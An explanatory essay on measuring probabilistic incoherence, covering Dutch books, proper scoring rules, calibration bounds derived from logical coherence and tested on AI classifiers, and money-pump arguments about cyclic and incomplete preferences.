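The two narrower ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The guaranteed profit is a third of the 0.0334 gap, or about 0.011. At least one of the three answers is off by at least that much, a little over one percentage point. The error is small, but rounding can't explain it. The models had to answer to four decimal places, and rounding a coherent answer that way moves it by at most 0.00005, so it can't create a guaranteed profit above that.

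How far off a probability is depends on what counts as the right probability. If the right probability is the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), the bound is correct but weak. In either world, the pair 0.6 and 0.6 contains an error of 0.6, but the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 also contains errors of 0.5.

The formula also covers yes-or-no answers if a yes counts as a probability of 1. Someone who believed all ten history books about the date of the battle would pay 10 cents for each of ten 10-cent tickets, and at most one would pay out, so the bettor's guaranteed profit is 0.9. If 100 answers can't all be true but any 99 of them can, the profit is only 0.01, less than from giving 0.6 to each of two claims that can't both be true. If the system gives each of those 100 answers a probability of 99% instead of certainty, the profit disappears. The author in the preface paradox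 can avoid a sure loss in the same way, by stating probabilities instead of flat beliefs.

### Other limits, other numbers

The guaranteed profit depends on how the stakes are limited, and limiting their total to 1 is only one option. Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger showed in 2015 how different limits correspond to different ways of measuring the distance to the coherent region. If the bettor can stake up to 1 on every question, the guaranteed profit is the smallest possible sum of the deviations from coherent probabilities. If the squares of the stakes can add up to at most 1, the guaranteed profit is the ordinary straight-line distance to the coherent region.

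Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who had studied degrees of incoherence earlier, also considered limits on what the parties could lose. If one side has to set aside the most it could lose on each bet separately, the sure loss can be expressed as a share of that money. A system that buys $1 tickets on A and "not A" at 60 cents each sets aside $1.20 and loses 20 cents, or one sixth. The bettor who sells the tickets could lose 40 cents on each, so the same 20 cents is a quarter of the 80 cents the bettor would set aside.

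| What may add up to at most 1 | Guaranteed profit from 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| The stakes | 0.10 |
| The squares of the stakes | 0.14 |
| The system's possible losses, bet by bet | 0.17 |
| No total; each stake separately is at most 1 | 0.20 |
| The bettor's possible losses, bet by bet | 0.25 |

The choice of row hardly matters for a single pair of outputs, but with more outputs it can decide which of two systems counts as worse. Suppose two systems each answer ten unrelated pairs of questions about a proposition and its negation. The first gives 0.55 and 0.55 every time. The second gives 0.6 and 0.6 once and is coherent on the other nine pairs. With a limit on the total stake, the first scores 0.05 and the second 0.10, so the second looks worse. With a separate limit on each stake, they score 1.0 and 0.2, so the first looks worse. Limiting the total stake is better for finding how far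 off at least one output must be, while limiting each stake separately is better for finding how much error there must be altogether.

Asking more questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because the bettor can always put a stake of zero on the new question and repeat the old bets. The new question may split a world in two, but the old tickets pay the same in both parts. In the stock example, 0.4000 and 0.3833 are coherent together, and the conflict appears only when the question about the wider range is added. If a judge adds a group of questions that has no logical connection with the earlier ones, the guaranteed profit is the larger of the two groups' profits. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems that have answered the same questions, and a score of zero may just mean that the judge asked too few questions.

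### What the sure loss is a symptom of

The bound on error doesn't depend on anyone betting. A judge who assumes that the right probabilities are coherent can treat L(p) as a distance. Many philosophers have also wanted the theorem to show that incoherent degrees of belief are irrational.

The prospect of losing money is a poor reason to think so, because nobody has to bet. Alan Hájek also points out that reversing every trade in a Dutch book guarantees the incoherent person a gain. He calls the reversed trades a Czech book. Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair. A coherent person can then be sure of a gain too, for example by paying 40 cents each for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and a ticket that pays $1 if A is false, but only an incoherent person will accept bets that guarantee a loss.

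Ramsey seems to have had a different defect in mind. He wrote that someone with such beliefs would choose differently depending on how the options were put to them. The football forecaster does this with tickets on a win and a draw, which together always pay the same as one ticket on "win or draw". The forecaster values the pair at 80 cents and the joint ticket at 70. Brian Skyrms likewise takes the laws of probability to be conditions for evaluating bets consistently, "no matter how described". On this reading, the sure loss is a symptom of inconsistent valuation, and the forecaster's valuations are inconsistent even if nobody offers a bet.

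In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) agrees that a Dutch book is a symptom of an underlying inconsistency, but disagrees with Ramsey and Skyrms about what is inconsistent. On their view, it is the forecaster's preferences among bets. Christensen imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences at all. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be hard to blame preferences it might have had in other circumstances.

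A defender of Ramsey could reply that a degree of belief is just a disposition to choose in certain ways. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, answers that confidence has many effects besides guiding choices. People become frightened as they grow more confident that a stranger is in the house, and patients often improve because they believe their medicine works.

Christensen instead connects beliefs to bets through justification. Someone who is two-thirds confident of P has a reason to regard a bet at 2 to 1 as fair, whether or not they want to make it. A set of odds is defective if anyone can work out a sure loss from the odds alone. If one person's beliefs justify all those odds, the defect must be in the beliefs.

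The weak point is the step from accepting bets separately to accepting them as a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might take either of two $2 bets but would be foolish to take both. Patrick Maher also objected to Christensen's first version that beliefs justify odds only if other things are equal, so the fault could lie in those other things and not in the beliefs. Christensen therefore restated the argument for a "simple agent", who cares only about money and values every dollar the same. For such an agent, one bet can't change the value of another, so bets that are fair separately should be fair together. If the simple agent's beliefs justify a set of bets that is sure to lose, the beliefs are defective. Christensen sees no reason why the same beliefs would be less defective in somebody with more complicated tastes.

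The Encyclopedia's entry rejects that last step. The simple agent gets into trouble through a combination of beliefs and values, so it doesn't follow that the beliefs are defective by themselves. Brian Hedden has found another gap, in the idea of a fair price. The usual calculation takes the probability of losing a bet on A to be 1 − p(A), which is 0.4 for the forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.6, but that forecaster gave "not A" a probability of 0.6. By the forecaster's numbers, buying a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so there is no obvious reason to accept the bet. The argument assumes that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, which is a large part of what it is supposed to prove. This seems a good reason to put more weight on the bound on error than on the charge of irrationality.

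Fermat's Last Theorem is true in every possible world, so anyone who gave it a probability of 50% before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s was incoherent, and would have accepted 50 cents for a ticket that was certain to pay a dollar. Susan Vineberg has used the theorem as a counterexample to the idea that incoherence always involves valuing one thing in two ways, since a person can be incoherent here with a single probability. That probability was 0.5 away from the only coherent value, 1. But if the right probability is the one the evidence supported at the time, 50% may not have been wrong, because a mathematician who had seen no proof had no grounds for certainty.

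## What incoherence implies for accuracy and calibration

Incoherence is a disadvantage even for forecasters who never bet. Weather services and forecasting contests grade probabilities with points, and under the usual scoring rules, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that would have scored better whatever happened.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The best known is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it stays dry. With several questions, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each question.

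Squaring looks arbitrary, but it gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who really thinks rain is 60% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Announcing 65% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.2425, as Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, calculate. They call a rule proper if honesty always pays in this way. Write s(1, x) for the penalty for announcing x when the event happens, and s(0, x) for the penalty when it doesn't. For a forecaster whose real probability is p, the expected penalty

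p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

must be smallest when x = p, and for no other x. Many authors call such rules "strictly proper".

The unsquared difference between probability and outcome fails this test. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, 0.47 for saying 65% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

### A better score in every world

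A system that assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.6 to "not A" gets a Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not A is true. Assigning 0.5 to each would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Lower Brier scores are better, so the coherent pair dominates the incoherent one.

Predd and colleagues prove that if a forecast for a finite list of events is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every world. If the forecast is coherent, any other forecast does worse in at least one world. Both results hold for every proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the penalty jump. De Finetti had begun this line of work with the Brier score, and in 1998 Joyce turned it into an argument about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Joyce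 listed conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proved that under every such measure an incoherent set of beliefs is less accurate in all worlds than some coherent one.

For the Brier score, a right-angled triangle shows how large the improvement is. The total penalty is the squared straight-line distance from the forecast to the world, since each question contributes the square of one difference. The nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The shortest path from a point to a line meets it at a right angle, and both worlds are on the line of coherent pairs. So (0.6, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and either world form a triangle with its right angle at (0.5, 0.5), and by Pythagoras's theorem

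0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02.

In the equation 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02, 0.52 is the old forecast's penalty, 0.50 is the new forecast's penalty, and 0.02 is the squared distance from the old forecast to the coherent region. For a system that answers yes to both A and "not A", the corresponding equation is 1 = 0.5 + 0.5.

With other sets of questions, the angle can be wider than a right angle. It can't be narrower, because no world lies on the forecast's side of the separating plane in the proof of the Dutch book theorem. A wider angle makes the long side longer, so the forecaster gains at least the squared distance. An example is the forecast that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 30% chance of surviving the group stage. The nearest coherent forecast is 40% for both.

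| World | Penalty for 50% and 30% | Penalty for 40% and 40% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina goes out in the group stage | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Argentina survives it but doesn't win | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Argentina wins | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Argentina lost the final, so the coherent forecast would have done better by 0.22.

These improvements are closely related to the bettor's profits. If the bettor's stakes are the differences between the nearest coherent probabilities and the stated ones, then in every world

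improvement = 2 × profit − squared distance.

If Argentina loses the final, the bettor makes 12 cents, and 2 × 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.22. De Finetti defined coherence in two ways, by bets and by Brier scores. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) recounts his proof that a person who wants to be coherent in both senses has to give the same forecasts for betting and for Brier scoring.

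Propriety implies that a coherent forecast is never dominated. A coherent forecast matches some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. Any other forecast has a higher expected penalty under those probabilities, so the other forecast's penalty must be higher in at least one world.

Hájek has insisted that the case for coherence needs this half of the theorem too, because one must show that the bad thing that happens to the incoherent doesn't also happen to everyone else. *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses a game called Name Your Fortune, where players get whatever sum they name. Whatever sum a player names, a larger one dominates it, so a player can't be criticized for making a dominated choice.

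### An improvement of 0.02 and a remaining error of 0.50

The dominating forecast is more accurate than the original but may still be far from correct. Replacing 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the penalty from 0.52 to 0.50, a cut of about 4%, and still leaves the judge with no idea whether A is true.

The theorem also doesn't imply that 0.5 and 0.5 is the right correction. Suppose the forecaster had good evidence for giving A 60% but was careless about "not A". The sensible repair is then 0.6 and 0.4, which scores 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if it is false. This repair doesn't dominate the original pair, because only coherent pairs that give A a probability between about 49% and 51% do.

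Coherent forecasts can also be much less accurate than incoherent ones. If A is true, the coherent forecasts of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for not-A receive a penalty of 1.62, about three times the penalty for 0.6 and 0.6. The incoherent forecasts 0.95 and 0.15 receive a penalty of 0.025, and changing them to the nearest coherent pair, 0.9 and 0.1, would lower it by only 0.005. A judge who preferred the more coherent of two forecasters could easily pick the less accurate one.

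The same geometry works if we measure accuracy against objective chances instead of outcomes. The lines from the nearest coherent forecast to the original forecast and to any point in the coherent region, including those between the corners, form at least a right angle. The chances are one of those points, so the nearest coherent forecast is closer to them than the original was, whatever they are. This holds for the list as a whole, but a single answer can get worse. If the chances of A and not-A are 0.6 and 0.4, replacing answers of 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the squared distance from 0.04 to 0.02, but the answer about A, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.1.

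### What the theorem assumes

The accuracy argument against incoherence depends heavily on using a proper penalty. If the penalty is the plain difference between each answer and the truth, any pair of answers has penalties that add up to 2 across the two worlds. The incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6 gets exactly 1 in each, so no other pair can beat it in both. In a race between three candidates, incoherence can even lower the penalty. A forecaster who gives each candidate one third gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whoever wins, while an incoherent forecaster who gives each of them zero gets a penalty of 1.

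Joyce has argued that any reasonable scoring rule must be proper. He claims that for every coherent forecast, there is some evidence to which it is the only rational response. Under an improper rule, someone who held certain coherent forecasts would expect another forecast to score at least as well and could rationally switch to it, so the original wouldn't be the only rational response. Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. A simpler reason for a judge to use a proper rule is that forecasters graded by an improper one may score better by misreporting what they think.

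The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports a more troublesome case from Ben Levinstein, in which how much a question matters depends on how things turn out. For example, having been right about a particular person's well-being becomes important to someone who meets them and falls in love, but hardly matters if the two never meet. When the weights on questions vary from world to world in this way, the total score is no longer proper, and the argument for coherence fails.

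Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties. Pettigrew announced a proof that doesn't need this assumption. It was flawed, but Nielsen and Alexander Pruss each found a correct one.

Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, then looked for the weakest condition to replace continuity. Roughly, the scores that coherent forecasts can earn must leave no gap along their outer edge. Pruss constructs a proper rule with such a gap for two possible outcomes, with higher scores better. Coherent forecasts that favour the first outcome, or neither, earn at most 0.71 points if the second occurs. All other coherent forecasts earn less than 0.71 if the first occurs. If the rule gave some incoherent forecast 1.2 points either way, no coherent forecast would beat it in both cases. The rule would still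 be proper, because anyone with a coherent forecast would expect that forecast to earn more than 1.2. The scoring rules in common use are continuous, so this possibility matters mainly to philosophers who want to know exactly which assumptions the argument needs.

With infinitely many questions, forecasts can expose someone to a certain betting loss even when no rival forecast scores better in every world. Schervish and colleagues consider probabilities like those in a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each with probability zero. Any finite set of these forecasts is coherent, but a bettor could get a $1 ticket on every number for nothing and be certain of collecting a dollar. The total Brier penalty is exactly 1 whichever ticket wins, and no rival forecast improves on that in every world. A rival would have to give some tickets nonzero probabilities, which adds a fixed amount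 to the penalty. The benefit from giving the winning ticket a higher probability is too small to offset that amount for all but finitely many tickets.

Domination returns if the forecasts are conditional. In another of their examples, a forecaster gives F a 50% probability, but would be certain of F on learning which whole number had come up, whatever it was. The combined penalty for the forecast of F and the conditional forecast for the number that comes up is 0.25 if F is true and 1.25 if it is false. A rival who says 75% for both gets lower penalties, 0.125 and 1.125. Both difficulties disappear if the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities must add up as those of finitely many do, and neither can arise for a judge who asks a finite number of questions.

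### Different rules, different improvements

Every proper continuous rule has some forecast that dominates a given incoherent one, but it needn't be the same forecast for all of them. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman made this into an objection to Joyce, and Pettigrew develops it with a character called Phil, who gives X a probability of 0.9 and "not X" a probability of 0.2. Compare the Brier score with two other proper rules. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The spherical rule awards q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) points, and more is better. The coherent forecasts that dominate Phil's under each rule are as follows:

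| Rule | Probability of X in the dominating forecasts |
|---|---|
| Spherical | 83.9% to 84.8% |
| Brier | 84.2% to 85.1% |
| Logarithmic | 84.9% to 85.9% |

The spherical and logarithmic ranges don't overlap. Pettigrew reports that no forecast at all, coherent or not, dominates Phil's under both rules.

Whether this answers the argument against Phil depends on what it means for several rules to be legitimate. If one of them is the true measure of accuracy and nobody knows which, Phil is uncertain about the measure as well as about X, and no alternative forecast is better than his in all four combinations of rule and world. If accuracy is instead vague, so that one forecast is more accurate than another only when every legitimate rule agrees, no forecast is more accurate than Phil's in both worlds. The argument succeeds only if each person has to pick one rule and stick to it. Pettigrew thinks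 this demands too much, because it is surely permissible to value accuracy without choosing between the rules.

Pettigrew's own answer to the objection is that accuracy must be symmetric, so that the distance from one list of probabilities to another is the same in both directions. That leaves only the Brier score. Joyce thinks this answer is unnecessary. He thinks the objection assumes that anyone who calls a forecast irrational must also say which forecast to adopt instead, and he rejects that assumption. Pettigrew rejects it too, but replies that his version of the objection never used it.

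Joyce also puts his argument in terms of evidence. If one forecast dominates another, he argues, every consistent body of evidence supports the dominating one better. Pettigrew concedes that this version probably still works if there is one true but unknown measure, since Phil would then know that some other forecast has better support, though not which one.

The objection weakens the claim that Phil is irrational more than it weakens the claim that he needlessly lost points. A judge who fixes the scoring rule in advance can name a forecast that would have scored better in both worlds. The choice of rule matters far more when the judge compares two forecasters and neither dominates the other. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that two strictly proper rules may rank the same forecasting systems differently if none of the systems is perfect.

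### Calibrated answers that contradict each other

A forecaster is calibrated if things given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. TypeSafe AI sells Jev, a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. In its documentation, the company described Jev as calibrated. It also showed Jev giving a question and its negation probabilities that added up to 1.19, and advised users not to expect separate answers to obey the rules of arithmetic. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that a model whose answers are incoherent in this way can still be calibrated.

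Suppose a system reads customers' messages, half of which ask for a refund. When asked whether a message requests a refund, it gives a probability of 1 for those that do and 0 for those that don't, so its answers are always right and therefore calibrated. When asked whether a message does not request a refund, it always answers 0.5, which is also calibrated because half the messages don't. The two probabilities for each message should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5 for messages that request a refund and 0.5 for the rest, so they are never coherent.

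Calibration does require coherence on average. If a system's answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event. The frequencies of different events in the same set of cases are always coherent, because each case belongs to exactly one possible world. In the refund example, both averages are 0.5. But if a system's answers to A and "not A" both averaged 0.6, it couldn't be calibrated on both questions.

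Making answers coherent can therefore worsen their calibration. The nearest coherent answers for the refund messages are 0.75 and 0.25 when the customer wants a refund, and 0.25 and 0.75 otherwise. This halves the Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.125. But things the system now calls 25% likely never happen, and things it calls 75% likely always happen. Kato gives another example, with three exclusive labels whose frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A system that always answers 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 is wrong about the frequencies by 0.167 on average. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, has a better Brier score but is wrong about the frequencies by 0.2 on average.

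Coherent answers can be badly calibrated too. Suppose A is the event that a fair coin lands heads, and a system gives A and "not A" probabilities of (0.3, 0.7) half the time and (0.7, 0.3) the other half, regardless of how the coin lands. Its answers are coherent because each pair adds up to 1. But events it calls 30% likely happen half the time, and so do those it calls 70% likely, so every probability is off by 0.2. A system that always answers 1 for A and 0 for "not A" when A never happens is also coherent, and its calibration error is 1, the largest possible.

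### How much miscalibration the answers alone can prove

Kato asks how large a system's calibration error must be, given only its answers and the logical relations between the questions. The result depends on which cases one groups when comparing stated probabilities with frequencies.

Suppose a system gives four pairs of answers to A and "not A", each in a quarter of cases: (0, ½), (1, ½), (0, ¾) and (1, ¼). Throughout, the error is averaged over the two questions. A judge who compares only the overall average answers with the overall frequencies can't prove any error, because both averages are ½, which is coherent, and A might happen half the time.

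Ordinary calibration is checked one question at a time, by grouping the cases in which the system gives the same answer. The system does best if A happens exactly when it gives A a 1. Its answers about A are then perfect. Its answers of ½ to "not A" are also calibrated, because it gives them in two of the four kinds of case and "not A" is true in one of those two. But "not A" always happens when the system says ¾ and never when it says ¼, so each of these answers is off by ¼. They make up half of the answers about "not A", so the calibration error on that question is ⅛, and the average over the two questions is 1/16.

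To show that no other truth would make the error smaller, Kato uses a bettor who never learns the outcomes and always counts the profit in the worst world. The stake on each question is at most 50 cents and may depend only on the system's answer to that question:

| Answers to A and "not A" | Bettor's trades | Profit in the worst world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and ½ | Buys A | 0 |
| 1 and ½ | Sells A | 0 |
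| 0 and ¾ | Buys both | $⅛ |
| 1 and ¼ | Sells both | $⅛ |

The average profit is $1/16. If the system were calibrated, no such trades could make money on average, because at each price the tickets would pay out as often as the price implied. More generally, the average profit can't exceed the calibration error, so the error is at least 1/16.

The bettor wants to buy "not A" when the answers are 0 and ½ and sell it when they are 1 and ½, but has to make the same trade both times because the price of "not A" is ½ in each case. If the bettor can see both answers before trading, the average profit rises to $3/16. That is the provable error under a stricter kind of calibration, in which the judge groups cases by the whole pair of answers. It is also the average distance from the answers to the coherent region. An auditor who reported that distance as ordinary calibration error would claim three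 times as much error as the answers can prove.

Kato's general theorem covers any system that gives finitely many different lists of answers. It equates two quantities:

smallest calibration error compatible with the answers = largest average profit in the worst world,

where the bettor's stakes may use only the information by which the judge groups the cases. If there is just one list of answers, this reduces to the Dutch book calculation with a separate limit on each stake. Like that calculation, it gives a total for the whole group of questions and doesn't show which of them is at fault.

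A lower bound of zero on calibration error means only that the judge hasn't refuted calibration. The bound is always zero for a single question that logic doesn't settle, because the event might happen exactly as often as the system says. The bound also stays the same when the world changes but the system's answers don't. Kato simulated a system that gave A and "not A" the same probability, and twice changed how A depended on the answers. The true calibration error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45, while the bound didn't change.

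Leaving out a possible world can produce a false proof of error. In Kato's example, a calibrated and coherent system classifies items into three categories, and a judge who forgets the third category derives an error of 0.2 when the true error is zero.

Exact grouping also allows a tiny change in the answers to cause a large jump in the provable error. If the refund system's constant answer of 0.5 changes to 0.499 for messages whose senders don't want a refund and 0.501 for those whose senders do, the provable error rises from 0 to just over 0.25. This happens because each answer now identifies one kind of message and, if the answers about A are right, "not A" is always true of one kind and never of the other. Rounding to two decimal places brings the bound back to zero. To avoid such jumps, Kato limits how fast the bettor's stake can change as the price changes. The resulting bound is smaller,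 sometimes far smaller, but it changes smoothly with the answers and is positive whenever the exact bound is.

### Four predictors on two data sets

Kato tested this smoother bound on four systems: Jev; Eikos-4B, an open-weight decision model; Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Eikos is based; and DeBERTa, an older type of text classifier. The systems sorted news articles into four topics (the AG News data set) and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia-14). For each news article, a system gave four probabilities for the choice among topics. It also gave, for each topic, the probability that the article was about it and the probability that it was not, for a total of 12 probabilities. Each encyclopedia entry required 47 probabilities.

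After a trial on 200 items from each data set, Kato preregistered the method and analysis, fixing them publicly before collecting the main data. The systems then answered questions about 2,000 to 10,000 items each. Jev did not meet the preregistered criterion for continuing with the encyclopedia entries, which left seven combinations of system and data set. For each, Kato calculated a certificate, a lower bound on the calibration error that allows for chance variation in the sample. All seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and the risk that any of them overstates the error is at most 5%.

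Kato also had the correct labels, which the certificates don't use, and estimated the actual calibration error from them:

| System | News: certificate | News: estimate with labels | Encyclopedia: certificate | Encyclopedia: estimate with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.059 | – | – |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

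The method established between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error without access to the correct answers. The certificates first became positive after 170 to 1,580 items. They assume that the items are independent draws from one source and that every item belongs to exactly one of the listed categories, which Kato didn't check.

A bettor who made the same trades regardless of the prices did almost as well as one who adjusted to them, so most of the provable error came from incoherence in the systems' average answers.

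Models with lower certificates didn't always give more accurate answers. On the news articles, DeBERTa had a lower certificate than Eikos (0.070 against 0.095) but a worse average Brier score (0.126 against 0.096).

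## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

A choice between two options has no Brier score, because no later event proves it right or wrong. Choices can still conflict with each other, and the usual argument against conflicting choices is again that the chooser can lose money. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) traces this argument to an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955.

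Gustafsson (2022) retells the story in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A university has three contracts for a new recruit: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher title costs only $500 in salary. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

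The recruit holds A. The dean hints that he might exchange it for C for a small payment, and the recruit pays him $20 to do so. The recruit then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The recruit now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. The scheme requires only that the recruit would pay something for each swap, and anyone who really prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least a little for it.

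### How many comparisons must be wrong

A cycle proves an error only if there is a correct ranking for the comparisons to match, as there is for rivers ranked by length. If a system answers that river A is longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, at least one answer is false. Reversing any one of them gives a consistent order, so any of the three could be the false one. Three of the six possible orders contradict one answer and the other three contradict two, so at least one answer is right.

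With more options, the judge can look for the smallest number of comparisons whose reversal removes every cycle. At least that many of the comparisons are wrong, for the same reason as with contradictory yes-or-no answers.

Suppose five options stand in a circle, and a system ranks each above the next two clockwise. Whichever option is truly best, the system has wrongly ranked two others above it. Its rankings of the other four still contain a cycle, so at least one of those is wrong too. At least three of the ten comparisons are therefore wrong, and some possible true orders contradict exactly three.

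*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) reports that Mark Dean and Daniel Martin refined the count in 2016. They gave each comparison a weight and looked for the set with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every cycle. A judge could give more weight to comparisons that seem more trustworthy, but would need a reason to trust them more.

Contracts and pizza toppings may have no correct ranking, so the case against a cycle among them has to rest on the money pump.

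### Agents that look ahead

The dean's scheme works on a recruit who treats every offer as the last. Losing money to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show bad preferences, so the argument needs a victim who knows the whole series of offers in advance. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that such a victim would see that the trades would lose him money.

The recruit can reason backwards. At the third offer they would pay to turn B into A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and $60 less. Keeping C is better, so the recruit pays $20 for C, refuses the second offer, and ends up with a contract they prefer to the original.

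Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, replied with a more persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer that the victim refuses and makes three offers in all. To keep things simple, suppose that only the swap from B to A costs money. The recruit will accept whatever comes third, because every offer is for something they prefer to what they hold. The rest follows by working backwards:

| After the first offer | If they accept the second offer | If they refuse it | What they choose |
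|---|---|---|---|
| They took C | They get B, then pay for A | They get B at the third offer | Paying for A |
| They kept A | They get C, then B | They get C at the third offer | B |

The first offer is therefore a choice between paying for A and ending up with B. The recruit prefers A to B even at a small price, so they make all three trades and pay for what they already had.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a weakness in this reasoning. The second row predicts what the recruit would do after refusing the first offer, but the same reasoning implies that refusing it is a mistake. A recruit who has just made one mistake may reasonably expect to make more, in which case the prediction fails.

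Their own pump puts the payment first. The dean first offers to withdraw the other contracts for $20. If the recruit refuses, he offers to swap A for B for free, and if the recruit refuses again, he offers to swap A for C for free. Accepting any offer ends the discussion. The recruit would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and the recruit would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus $20, and the recruit pays the $20, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

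This argument doesn't assume that the recruit will judge well after making a mistake. Suppose it were reasonable to refuse both of the first two offers. The recruit would still trust their own judgment at the third and expect to take C, so refusing B would have been unreasonable. Anyone who had reasonably refused to pay would therefore take B next. But they prefer A minus $20 to B, so refusing to pay was unreasonable too. The same scheme works for cycles of any length. If the preferences hold despite price differences of one cent, a long enough series of offers extracts more than a million dollars.

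The argument still assumes that agents judge an offer only by what can happen from then on. A recruit who resolved to refuse every offer, and stuck to it even when the dean offered C, would keep both A and the $20. Gustafsson rejects this way out. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in some possible situation, however unlikely.

Some apparent cycles come from describing the options too coarsely. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home. Staying at home feels cowardly to this person only when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, the cycle disappears. But if any difference were enough to split an option in two, nobody could ever have cyclic preferences.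 Gustafsson therefore allows a split only when it is rational to care about the difference.

### Options that an agent declines to rank

An agent's preferences may have no cycles because they are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with a dollar. If they had been indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the egg with the dollar.

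Completeness is one of four axioms in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences among gambles satisfy all four exactly when the agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of numerical values assigned to the outcomes. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to show that any other agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem concerns probabilities and places no constraint on preferences. The "complete class theorem" is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

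In a money pump, someone who owns the egg might swap it for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar poorer. They could also refuse either swap, so an exploiter can't count on getting the dollar.

Gustafsson constructs a pump that does force the loss, given a rule of caution: don't pass up a sure thing for a course that could end in something worse and can't end in anything better. The owner of the egg gets up to four offers, and accepting one ends the series:

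1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse, since they can't rank the egg against the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album at a worse price, with no prospect of anything they prefer to the album, so they would accept the third offer. At the second offer, they might also accept or refuse, since they can't rank the egg minus $2 against the album. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, with no prospect of anything better. So a cautious owner accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg they could have kept for free.

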